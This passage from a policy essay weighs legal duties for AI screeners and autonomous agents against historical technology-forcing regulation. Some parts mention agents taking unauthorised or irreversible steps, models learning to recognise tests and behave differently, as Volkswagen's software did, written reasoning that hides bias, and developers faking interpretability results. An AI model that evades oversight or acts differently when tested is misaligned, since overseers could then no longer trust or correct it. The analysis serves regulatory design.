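*Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces result duties to the Code of Hammurabi, which punished a builder with death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner, but did not tell him how to build it. Under a result duty, the screener's supplier could use any method that met the two-point limit. If debiasing failed, no screener would meet the limit and people would go back to reading applications. The duty therefore includes the default, so the losses should be close to those of the conditional rule. This depends on the regulator measuring the right thing and on the legislature keeping the limit when every supplier complains at once.

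A duty to achieve a result is much weaker when applied to the agent. A regulator can't confirm in advance that an agent will never take an unauthorised step, and a fine afterwards does little good if the damage is irreversible.

Coglianese and Lazer suggest that result duties suit problems where the government can measure the outcome cheaply, and that technique duties suit industries whose members work in similar ways and change slowly. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for process duties. By this reasoning, the screener should have a result duty, since anyone with the data can count its recommendations, and the agent should have a process duty.

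### How better measurement broke the Delaney clause

In 1958 the US Congress passed a law on food additives that included the Delaney Clause, which barred any additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal" and set no minimum dose. At the time, toxicologists had tested few chemicals, and chemists usually measured residues in parts per million. Over the next three decades, toxicologists found many more that caused tumours in rodents at high doses, and chemists learned to detect residues in parts per billion and then per trillion. The ban came to cover more and more food, although its wording had hardly changed.

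Pesticides caused the most trouble. The law treated a pesticide residue as an additive if processing concentrated it beyond the limit for the raw crop, as can happen when tomatoes become paste. A National Research Council committee warned in 1987 that the clause could keep out new pesticides that were safer than the ones farmers already used. The Environmental Protection Agency then decided to allow residues that posed a negligible risk. Campaigners sued, and in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not make this exception. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result".

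The clause still applies to other additives, and a similar one applies to food colourings. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used the colourings clause to withdraw its approval of the dye Red No. 3, which had caused tumours in male rats, though the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

The Delaney clause was simple, and it gave officials nothing to bargain away under pressure from industry. In 1958 nobody could estimate the cancer risk of a tiny dose with any confidence, so a complete ban may have been reasonable. But Congress gave no agency the power to exempt tiny doses once scientists could estimate the risk, and took 38 years to correct this for pesticides.

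A law against biased screeners could repeat the mistake by banning any statistically detectable difference between groups. Suppose a screener recommends about half of all applicants, and the regulator tests it on n men and n women. The standard error of the difference between their recommendation rates is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), or about 0.71/√n. A test at the usual 95% level detects a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.39/√n.

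| Applicants tested in each group | Smallest difference the test detects |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.4 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.44 percentage points |

A screener with a true gap of two points would usually pass the smallest test and almost certainly fail the largest, so suppliers would quickly learn to run small tests.

The legislature can avoid this by setting a tolerance and making the supplier prove that the gap is below it. If the tolerance is two percentage points and the supplier observes a gap of one, it needs about 19,000 applicants in each group for the gap plus its margin of error to stay below the tolerance. More data then helps a supplier whose product meets the requirement.

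Progress in interpretability could make a rule unworkable in the same way. A statute might forbid the release of any model with an internal representation of deception. But a model needs such a representation to follow the plot of a detective novel, so researchers with better tools would probably find one in every capable model. The statute would have to specify which uses of the representation it forbids.

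### Process duties and compliance on paper

US Department of Agriculture inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, so in 1996 the department imposed a process duty. It began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a plant lists the hazards at each stage of production, identifies the points where it can control them, and sets and monitors a limit for each point. When a limit is exceeded, the plant must find the cause, prevent it from recurring and keep the affected food off the market. The plant chooses its own limits and methods.

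The developer of an autonomous agent could work the same way. One hazard might be that the agent obtains passwords it does not need, and the control might be a separate system that issues each password for a single task. If interpretability matured, the developer could add it to the plan without waiting for parliament to change the law. Otherwise, the developer would have to use other controls, such as giving the agent less access.

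The duty needs to specify what happens when no control is adequate. A meat plant in that position is not allowed to sell the affected meat, but a developer whose only duty is to plan can record that a risk remains and release the agent anyway. Article 9 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to bring the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and the supplier makes that judgement first.

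A duty to plan can require very little. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act makes companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, and an authorised planner must certify each plan. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies don't have to follow their plans and that the public can't see them, and they expect that a company probably won't carry out a costly plan unless the regulator can make it take the public's goals seriously. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them. But the developers write the frameworks themselves, so they can limit what they promise.

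*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies. Guidelines and toolkits had become more common and the work more professional, but staff often lacked the training and organisational support to do it well. Most of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so this literature is much better evidence of how companies follow these processes than of whether the processes reduce harm. Deng and colleagues want regulation to put "substantive accountability" ahead of procedural compliance.

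Inspectors can help by running their own tests as well as checking documents. Under HACCP, they may take their own food samples. Similarly, a regulator could plant a password that the agent doesn't need where the agent will find it, then see whether the developer's controls stop the agent from using it.

### "State of the art" when the art is poor

Under a state-of-the-art clause, the required level rises as research advances, without parliament having to amend the law. A supplier that complied last year may have to adopt a better debiasing method this year. But if the research fails, the state of the art is a method that works badly, and a supplier that uses it still complies.

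The clause can be written to have the opposite effect. German atomic law required precautions in line with the "state of science and technology". In 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this as requiring whatever precautions were considered necessary in light of the latest science. If engineers could not yet build them, the authorities had to refuse the licence. If a technical fix fails, a duty to take only feasible precautions is therefore permissive, while a duty to take all necessary precautions amounts to a ban.

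The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, combines a moving standard with a result in its ban on AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban exempts systems whose supplier has adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, so a supplier with the newest filter would still be in breach if the filter did not work.

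Somebody also has to decide what the state of the art is. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) was a US case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive forecasts. Judge Learned Hand refused to treat common practice as the standard, since a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device. The AI Act's phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" is easily read as meaning common practice. The problem is worse for frontier models because a handful of companies largely determine what the state of the art is, and they could keep an expensive safety method out of the standard by not adopting it.

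### Duties to explain a decision

Some duties work without any progress in research. Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, lenders had to give the specific principal reasons for an adverse credit decision even if they used complex algorithms, including machine learning. Under this reading, a lender whose model is too opaque to yield reasons has to use another model. The lender bears the risk that interpretability research fails, which seems fair, since it chose the model.

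The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, reports that the circular was one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day and that consumers' lawyers can still use them in litigation. The withdrawal did not repeal the duty, which comes from the statute and Regulation B. The law firm Mitchell Sandler's *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025) found nothing novel in the circular's ideas.

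In a larger change, the CFPB issued a rule in April 2026, effective 21 July, that removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that harmed one group disproportionately. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes in the rule, and none concerns the reasons for a refusal. Federal credit regulation therefore still requires lenders to explain refusals but no longer makes them liable for the unequal results of neutral policies. Some states still regulate results. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender whose AI models could have disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

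Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

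Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

A supplier can provide the kind of explanation the court suggested without looking inside the model. Suppose the applicant screener has a pass mark of 60 and gives a woman 57. The supplier runs her application again with small changes and finds that she would have scored 62 with a one-year employment gap instead of a three-year one, and 61 with two more years of experience. Both findings are true and useful. If the gap was parental leave, for example, she has grounds for a complaint.

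But the supplier can choose which of the two to tell her, and neither shows that the screener's treatment of gaps mostly harms women. She would need other people's results to find that out, so an explanation can complement a duty about group results but cannot replace it. The supplier also has to produce the explanation by rerunning the model, because Karvonen and Marks found that models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias in their decisions.

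For the agent, the equivalent duty might be, "The developer shall record each consequential step, the instruction it followed and the person who approved it." An investigator could then establish what the agent did and who allowed it, even if nobody could explain why the model acted as it did. The record would not prevent the harm, so it would have to accompany a duty that does.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

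Article 10 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data and take appropriate measures against them. It doesn't prescribe a debiasing technique or set a maximum difference between groups. It also applies to data sets rather than decisions, so a supplier could examine its data carefully and still sell a screening system that ranks people unfairly.

A supplier can't check whether its screener treats ethnic groups differently without knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity. But the GDPR generally prohibits the use of ethnicity and other "special categories" of data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to suppliers and users of all AI systems and models.

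A company may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if it cannot do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must protect the sensitive data, give no other party access to them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The newly included companies may use sensitive data this way, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

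The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had criticised the draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted the idea in principle, because uncorrected bias may harm more people than using the data does. But they wanted to keep the existing standard of "strictly necessary", which the Commission had proposed to replace with "necessary". They wanted the permission to cover systems outside the high-risk list only where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm, and they asked for examples of such systems.

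According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), a European doctors' committee also asked for strict necessity, the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about extending the exception to all AI systems, and the technology industry group CCIA Europe welcomed the extension. The final text restores strict necessity and gives the example of scoring tools that public bodies use to assess permit applications. It limits the permission to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, but does not add the separate test of seriousness that the authorities wanted.

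If debiasing fails, this permission will have let companies collect sensitive data about people they could not help. They could still use the data to show that a screener discriminates, which is valuable if the law then takes the screener off the market. But the conditions on the permission make some of this work harder. A company that deletes the data after correcting a bias has to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned. And if no other party may see the data, an independent laboratory can't repeat the supplier's test on them.

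Suppliers may also have less need for the data. Karvonen and Marks built their correction from simple artificial data, so a supplier using their method would struggle to argue that it needed data on real people's ethnicity to correct the model. The supplier might still need that data to check the result.

### The political objection to debiasing

*Beyond Debiasing* (Balayn and Gürses, 2021), a report commissioned by the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects to relying on debiasing even where it works. It argues that EU policy documents treated discrimination by AI mainly as a flaw in data sets that engineers could remove. The company that provides the system then decides what counts as discrimination, when it has occurred and what would be enough to correct it. These are political questions, and the company has a commercial interest in the answers.

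They also argue that a narrow focus on bias keeps legislators from asking whether anyone should use the system at all. A police force could use a tool that predicts crime equally accurately for every group and still send more officers to neighbourhoods it already watches too closely. Debiasing would make the tool easier to defend and perhaps more widely used. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* cites their work and similarly argues that attention to debiasing can distract from more important harms.

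The best reply is that a legislature can use measurements of bias without letting companies settle the political questions. It can name the fairness measure in the statute, as the screener's result duty does, and leave only the engineering to the supplier. People who suffer discrimination also need the measurements. Without that evidence, the woman with the employment gap can't show that the screener harms women as a group. If people go back to reading applications, she will face managers whose past decisions biased the screener.

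Balayn and Gürses would probably accept part of this. They recommend independent audits, and they would keep debiasing for the narrow applications it suits. Their objection is strongest against laws like Article 10, which require "appropriate" measures and, at least at first, let the supplier decide what is appropriate.

The reply does not work for systems that would be objectionable even if they treated every group alike. A legislature that does not want employers to judge applicants by their facial expressions should ban the practice, and need not wait for debiasing research.

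## Requiring a technology before it exists

A legislature that wants better debiasing can try to speed up the research by setting a limit that no product on the market meets, giving companies a few years to comply, and punishing those that miss the deadline. Lawyers call such a rule technology-forcing. The screener's two-point limit would be technology-forcing if parliament passed it when no screener could meet it and set it to take effect in 2030.

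Definitions of technology forcing differ in how much of the technology must already exist. In the strict sense, a technology-forcing rule sets a deadline for a result that no existing technology can deliver. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) uses a milder definition, in which the technology has already worked in an experiment or pilot but nobody has developed it for wide commercial use.

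### How the pressure works

For the screener, the statute might require that from January 2030 recommendation rates by race and sex differ by at most two percentage points. A supplier that misses this target pays a penalty. A supplier that has tried in good faith and failed can apply for one more year, during which the limit is four points. The statute doesn't prescribe a method, so suppliers can look for the cheapest one.

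Suppliers have to believe that the government will collect the penalty. Suppose the research would cost a supplier $40 million and has a 50% chance of success. If the statutory penalty is $1 billion but the supplier sees only a 5% chance that the government would collect it, the expected penalty is $50 million. Research would cut that by half, saving $25 million, which is less than the research costs, so the supplier doesn't do it. With a penalty of $200 million and a 60% chance of collection, the expected penalty is $120 million. Research would then save $60 million, so the supplier has a financial reason to do it even though the fine is smaller.

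Companies can also influence how likely a penalty is to be collected. A government can punish one supplier that misses a deadline its rivals meet, but if they all miss it, the government has to either relax the deadline or harm the whole industry. This gives companies a reason to slow development together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

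### Car exhausts, 1970 to 1981

In the 1950s Los Angeles County wanted cars sold there to have pollution controls. As the National Research Council recounts, the county's lawyer advised that any such requirement would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". California's 1960 device law followed the same principle, but Congress took the opposite course in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Edmund Muskie, the act's chief Senate sponsor, said industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

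The Act required 90% cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by the 1975 model year, with an extra year for nitrogen oxides. Companies could use any technology, but they could not sell a model without a federal certificate. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each uncertified car, far more than an ordinary new car cost. To get a one-year suspension, a company had to show that effective technology was unavailable and that it had made all good-faith efforts to meet the standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had to find the suspension essential to the public interest, and it could not grant one if the National Academy of Sciences had found that the technology was available.

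Five companies applied in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, refused them all. The Academy had just concluded that the technology was not yet available, and hardly any test car had met the limits over the required 50,000 miles. But his staff disagreed with the Academy after adjusting the companies' results. They assumed, for example, that owners would replace the catalyst once and that petrol would contain very little lead.

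In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA administrator. Judge Harold Leventhal agreed that the companies had to prove the technology was unavailable, but held that an agency relying on a prediction must show that its method is reliable. He then compared the two possible mistakes. If the EPA wrongly granted a suspension, one year's new cars would be somewhat dirtier. If it wrongly refused, factories might close or, more likely, the government would relax the limits at the last minute. A late relaxation would have penalized Ford for its apparent lead over its rivals, because Ford would already have committed to cars that drove worse than those its competitors could then sell.

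Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973 but set interim limits. Nationally, these required cuts of about 63% in hydrocarbons and 56% in carbon monoxide from 1970 levels. In California the required cuts were about 78% and 74%, strict enough to make companies start fitting catalysts there. More delays followed, some because of the oil crisis and some because officials feared that catalysts would emit sulphuric acid.

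| Pollutant | Limit for a 90% cut (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with some exceptions |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

The law failed when judged by its deadlines, but the rapid spread of catalysts is hard to explain without it. The National Research Council reports that no new car in the 1974 model year had a catalyst and that about 81% had one a year later. These first catalysts controlled hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. In 1981 manufacturers introduced the three-way catalyst, which also controls nitrogen oxides, and 69% of that year's cars had a three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both. European governments, by contrast, required new exhaust controls only after those controls had succeeded in the American market.

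Chemists had known since the 1950s that a catalyst could clean exhaust gas. The remaining problems were durability and lead, which ruins catalysts. The EPA dealt with lead by requiring large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. Firms such as Engelhard, which made catalysts, and Corning, which made the ceramic cores, stood to gain a new market, so they had no reason to tell Congress that the task was impossible. Honda then showed that its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalyst, which made the larger carmakers' complaints less convincing.

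Officials could also measure the result. Before production, a manufacturer has to show that its cars will stay within the limits for their useful life, which was 120,000 miles when the National Research Council wrote. Manufacturers and agencies then test cars already in use, and the agencies can order a recall.

### California's electric car quotas

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. General Motors had just unveiled a promising electric prototype. The production version, the EV1, had lead-acid batteries and went less than 100 miles on a charge.

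In 1996, after an expert panel reported that better batteries would not be ready in time, the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 in return for a promise of demonstration cars. In 1998 it began giving partial credit for very clean petrol cars, and later for hybrids. A federal judge blocked the programme in 2002. The next year the board let companies meet part of their obligation by building about 250 hydrogen fuel-cell cars between them.

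The batteries came from consumer electronics. Sony started selling lithium-ion cells for camcorders in 1991, and demand from phone and laptop makers drove years of improvement. Tesla, founded in 2003, built cars around such cells and sold its surplus credits to carmakers that had missed their quotas. The board tightened the quotas again in 2012, and by 2024 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were zero-emission cars or plug-in hybrids.

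The version the board adopted in 2022 starts the quota at 35% for the 2026 model year and raises it to 100% in 2035. California needs a federal waiver to set its own car standards. The EPA granted one in December 2024, but in June 2025 the president signed a congressional resolution revoking it. California sued the same day, arguing that Congress cannot cancel a waiver this way. The state cannot enforce the new quotas unless it wins.

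People still disagree about whether this mandate worked. It did not make the established carmakers invent a good battery by the original deadline of 1998, which was well over a decade too early, and much of the improvement in batteries would have happened without any car law. But the credits helped a new company survive, and the exemptions put cleaner petrol cars on the road.

### Quotas for a fuel that nobody sold

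In December 2007 Congress required fuel companies to blend rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from inedible plant matter such as straw and wood chips. Nobody was selling the fuel commercially at the time. The quota began at 100 million gallons in 2010 and was set to reach 16 billion in 2022.

The statute required the EPA to forecast each year how much cellulosic fuel would be available and, if the forecast was below the quota, to reduce the quota to match. Refiners that could not find enough fuel bought waiver credits from the agency, at 78 cents a gallon in 2012.

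| Year | Quota in the statute (million gallons) | Quota after the EPA's waiver | Recorded production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45 | about 0.02 |

Even after reductions of 93% or more, the forecasts were far too high. Refiners had to pay for not using a fuel that did not exist, and their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, sued.

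The EPA defended its 2012 figure partly by arguing that a generous forecast would encourage the industry to grow. The same appeals court that had decided the carmakers' case rejected that argument in *API v. EPA* (2013). The statute required the agency to project the volume available, and the court held that a projection must aim at accuracy. The agency could not deliberately favor overestimates, although its projection could turn out to be wrong.

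The EPA had cited earlier cases in which courts accepted technology-forcing. Judge Stephen Williams replied that the companies in those cases could help develop the technology, whereas refiners were only captive customers of the fuel producers. He summed up the agency's policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The decision left Congress free to set ambitious targets, but it stopped the agency from using the annual forecast, which was supposed to offer a way out of those targets, to apply more pressure.

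The quota later grew because of a fuel few people had foreseen, gas collected from landfills. In 2014 the EPA decided that this gas could count as cellulosic biofuel, since much of the rotting waste is paper and food. By 2022 the requirement was 630 million gallons, about 4% of the original figure, and nearly all of what companies supplied was landfill gas. The gas has some environmental value, but Congress had wanted liquid fuel made from straw and wood.

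### Carbon capture and "adequately demonstrated"

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act covers power plants and factories. It requires the EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost and energy needs into account, and to set a limit that this system can achieve. A plant can meet the limit in any way it likes, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024) explains. Court decisions from the 1970s let the agency project from existing technology into the near future, as long as the projection is reasonable and not a "crystal ball" inquiry.

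In May 2024 the agency chose carbon capture, in which a plant removes carbon dioxide from its exhaust gas and stores it underground. Coal plants that would run beyond 2038 and new gas plants that run most of the time had to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by January 2032. Coal plants that would close before 2039 only had to burn 40% gas along with their coal from 2030, and those that would close before 2032 were exempt.

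Twenty-seven states and many industry groups sued. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that section 111 is not a technology-forcing provision and that the agency had relied on speculation. Supporters said the agency had been fairly cautious. Rothschild (2024), a professor, told the court that the rule rested on stronger research and technical demonstrations than earlier section 111 standards. The EPA told the Supreme Court that carbon capture was adequately demonstrated, according to Power Magazine's *Supreme Court Showdown*. The Court let the rule stand while the case continued, although Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the challengers were likely to win on at least some points.

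Then the administration changed, and the agency argued the other side. In its proposal to repeal the rule, EPA (2025) went through the same projects and reached the opposite conclusion. The most important was Boundary Dam, a 110-megawatt coal unit in Canada that has captured carbon since 2014. The share of its carbon dioxide that it captures over a year depends on three quantities:

share captured = share of gas treated × share of carbon dioxide removed from that gas × share of the time the capture plant runs

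In an early three-day test, the unit captured 89.7% of its carbon dioxide. Before 2023, however, its operator treated at most about 75% of the gas and removed 90% of the carbon dioxide from it, so the overall capture rate was at most about 67.5% before any downtime. EPA reports that the unit never captured more than 63% in a calendar year between 2015 and 2022. After improvements, the operator treated up to 95% of the gas and removed 87% of the carbon dioxide from it, for an overall rate of up to 83%. If the capture plant runs 85% of the time, as it did on average in 2024, the yearly rate is about 70%.

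Petra Nova, in Texas, removed 92.4% of the carbon dioxide from the gas it treated over three years. But it treated only part of the exhaust from a 610-megawatt unit, equivalent to 240 megawatts, so at full load it captured about 36% of the unit's emissions. It also got its steam and electricity from a separate gas-fired unit, whose emissions it did not capture.

The dispute is mainly about what counts as a demonstration. Petra Nova qualifies if it is enough for equipment to have removed 90% of the carbon dioxide from a large stream of gas, but neither project qualifies if a whole plant has to reach 90% over a year. CATF and NRDC (2025), two environmental groups, replied that the agency had been right the first time and was now inventing a new legal test. Columbia University's Sabin Center also called the new finding erroneous.

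The yearly numbers favor the 2025 proposal's argument. But the plants had until 2032, and the law allows some projection. To limit how much, EPA pointed to the Act's requirement to review new-source standards at least every eight years. It argued that a technology that needs a whole review cycle or longer to develop is not adequately demonstrated now. The 2032 deadline fell just within eight years of the rule, so EPA's argument also depends on its claim that nothing in the record showed capture would reach 90% in that time. Boundary Dam's improvement from 63% to perhaps 70% is evidence of slow progress.

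The agency signed the final repeal on 14 September 2026. It removed the capture requirements and all the limits for existing coal, oil and gas steam plants. The repeal took effect on 16 November, according to *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. EPA (2026) said in its fact sheet that the technology was not available "at the scale and pace required". The agency kept some efficiency standards for new plants but proposed to repeal those too, along with an older standard for new coal plants that relies on partial capture. It held hearings on that proposal in October, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*.

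The association of investor-owned utilities supported repealing the capture standards (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*). Xinhua's *U.S. agency repeals major greenhouse gas emissions standards for power plants* (2026) predicted that opponents of the repeal would sue immediately. No plant had to meet the 90% requirement, so nobody will learn whether the deadline would have forced the technology to improve. The EPA estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion. Even if that is too high, it suggests how much companies stood to gain by waiting for an election instead of building capture systems.

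### What separated the cars from the biofuel

These four cases suggest where to look but can't prove much, particularly since all four are American and legal scholars remember them because they were dramatic.

| Condition | Car exhausts | Electric cars | Cellulosic biofuel | Carbon capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known technical route | Catalysts worked but wore out | Cars worked, batteries were too weak | Pilot plants only | Worked on part of a plant's gas |
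| Suppliers outside the regulated industry | Catalyst and ceramics firms | Battery makers, years later | Start-ups, several of which went bankrupt | Makers of capture equipment |
| Credible penalty | Yes, once interim limits applied | Weak, because the board kept retreating | Charged to refiners, who could not make the fuel | Repealed before the deadline |
| Measurable result | Grams per mile | Cars sold | Gallons sold | Share captured over a year |
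| Graduated exit | One year, with interim limits | Credits for cleaner petrol cars | Automatic waiver and paid credits | Lighter duties for plants that close early |

All four results were measurable, so measurement cannot explain why only one of the rules worked quickly. Measurement was still necessary, because without yearly figures from Boundary Dam, the agency could have kept citing the three-day test.

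Every rule also had an exit, but the conditions differed. Carmakers that got their extra year still had to meet limits strict enough to bring catalysts into California. The electric car quotas for 1998 to 2002 were dropped in exchange for a small demonstration programme, which gave companies much less to work towards. A Clean Air Act provision added in 1977 deals with the problem that Leventhal saw with Ford. It lets makers of heavy engines that miss a standard keep selling them if they pay a penalty on each one. The penalty rises over time, and the EPA must set it high enough to remove the disadvantage to competitors that complied.

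The most important factor was whether engineers knew how to approach the problem. In 1970 they could list what catalysts needed, which was a longer life and cleaner fuel, whereas batteries in 1990 needed a different chemistry. A deadline can make a company spend money on a problem that engineers know how to approach, but it does much less when they are waiting for a discovery.

### Forcing better debiasing

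Debiasing resembles the catalyst in 1970. Karvonen and Marks have shown it working on a small scale, and engineers can list the remaining problems, such as biases that changing a name does not reveal. University groups and auditing firms work on debiasing but don't sell screeners, so they could do for debiasing what Engelhard and Corning did for the catalyst.

The penalty would also be credible, because employers could go back to human readers if the government ordered screeners off the market. A two-point limit taking effect in three or four years, with an interim limit of perhaps four points, therefore seems reasonable to try.

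The duty should fall on the company that can change the model. An employer that rents a screener cannot edit the model's activations, and neither can a supplier that has built its product on another company's closed model. Fining the employer repeats the mistake that Williams mocked in the biofuel case, unless employers can easily switch to a better product.

Suppliers may also comply with the statute without achieving its purpose. If it measures only differences in how men's and women's names are treated, suppliers will remove those differences and keep the penalty for employment gaps. Their figures would improve every year while many of the women who had been losing out on jobs continued to do so.

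### Forcing interpretability

The case for giving AI developers a legal deadline for interpretability starts with car emissions rules. In 1972, carmakers and the National Academy of Sciences both said the technology to meet the new limits was unavailable, but three years later catalytic converters were in four out of five new cars. AI developers earn money from what their agents can do, and customers can't tell whether anyone understands why an agent behaves well, so developers have little commercial reason to pay for interpretability research. A deadline would give them one, and would create customers for independent laboratories. A developer that missed the deadline would have a workable fallback, because its agent could keep operating with a person approving each consequential step.

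Interpretability is weaker than the 1970 catalyst on nearly every condition. Researchers have demonstrations, such as the deception probe, but these are limited, like Boundary Dam's three-day test and Petra Nova's partial stream. If a method can describe 40% of what matters in a model, and finds 90% of the hidden mechanisms in that part, it finds 36% overall. Nobody can calculate the real figure because nobody knows how much the method leaves out.

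Outside suppliers are also in a worse position than Corning, which could buy a car and test its ceramics on it, because a laboratory needs the developer's permission to examine the inside of a frontier model. And since only a handful of companies build such models, they could all miss a deadline together and tell the government that enforcing it would hand the industry to a foreign rival.

The most serious objection is that a deadline would reward developers for appearing to have a solution. Consider a developer in the same position as the earlier supplier, with a $40 million research programme, a 50% chance of success and an expected penalty of $120 million for failure. Honest research would cost it 40 + 0.5 × 120 = $100 million on average. If it could instead spend $5 million on a method that looks convincing but does not work, and the regulator had a probability d of noticing and applying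 the same penalty, the average cost would be 5 + 120d million dollars. That is less than $100 million unless d is above 79%.

A larger penalty helps less than one might expect. In general, if research costs R, the imitation costs a, the chance that research succeeds is s, and the expected penalty is P, honest research is cheaper only when

d > (1 − s) + (R − a)/P

As the fine P grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. The chance of catching an imitation must therefore exceed the chance that honest research fails, however large the fine. If interpretability has a 20% chance of maturing by the deadline, the regulator must catch more than 80% of imitations.

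A graduated exit improves matters considerably. If a developer that proves it made a real effort pays only a quarter of the penalty when the research fails, honest research costs 40 + 0.5 × 30 = $55 million, and the regulator needs to catch only about 42% of imitations. The good-faith condition in the 1970 Act served a similar purpose. A graduated exit does require officials who can distinguish serious research from a well-staffed imitation.

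Car regulation also shows what happens when detection is poor. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Inspectors also have no similarly simple way to check the reasons behind an agent's behaviour.

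A legislature could still require progress on the parts of interpretability that it can measure. It might require developers to find a rising share of the mechanisms that independent auditors plant in their models, starting with a share that the best teams can already find. It could also require developers to give outside laboratories access to their models, which doesn't depend on any new discovery. If a statute instead ordered developers to "understand" their models by 2030, they would mostly produce documents.

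Leventhal's comparison of mistakes gives a different result for autonomous agents. He favoured extra time because a wrongly granted suspension meant one more year of dirty cars, and the air would recover. An agent that gets an extra year of unsupervised work could do irreversible damage. Developers that miss an interpretability deadline can reasonably have more time for the research, as long as a person continues to approve the agent's consequential steps until the research is finished.

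## Rules that start or end when a technical fix is ready

A technology-forcing rule needs a date, and legislators can only guess at it. They can avoid guessing by using a readiness condition, a clause that starts or ends a legal duty when a technical fix, a standard or a tool becomes available. A law might require the supplier of an applicant-screening tool to correct bias once a debiasing method exists. Or it might require a person to approve an autonomous agent's consequential steps until interpretability methods pass a test.

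Until the research is finished, these clauses leave the screener on the market with no duty attached and keep the agent restricted. If the research fails, both situations could last forever. A legislature can prevent this for the screener by adding a backstop date, after which the duty applies whether or not the method is ready.

### California waits for two devices

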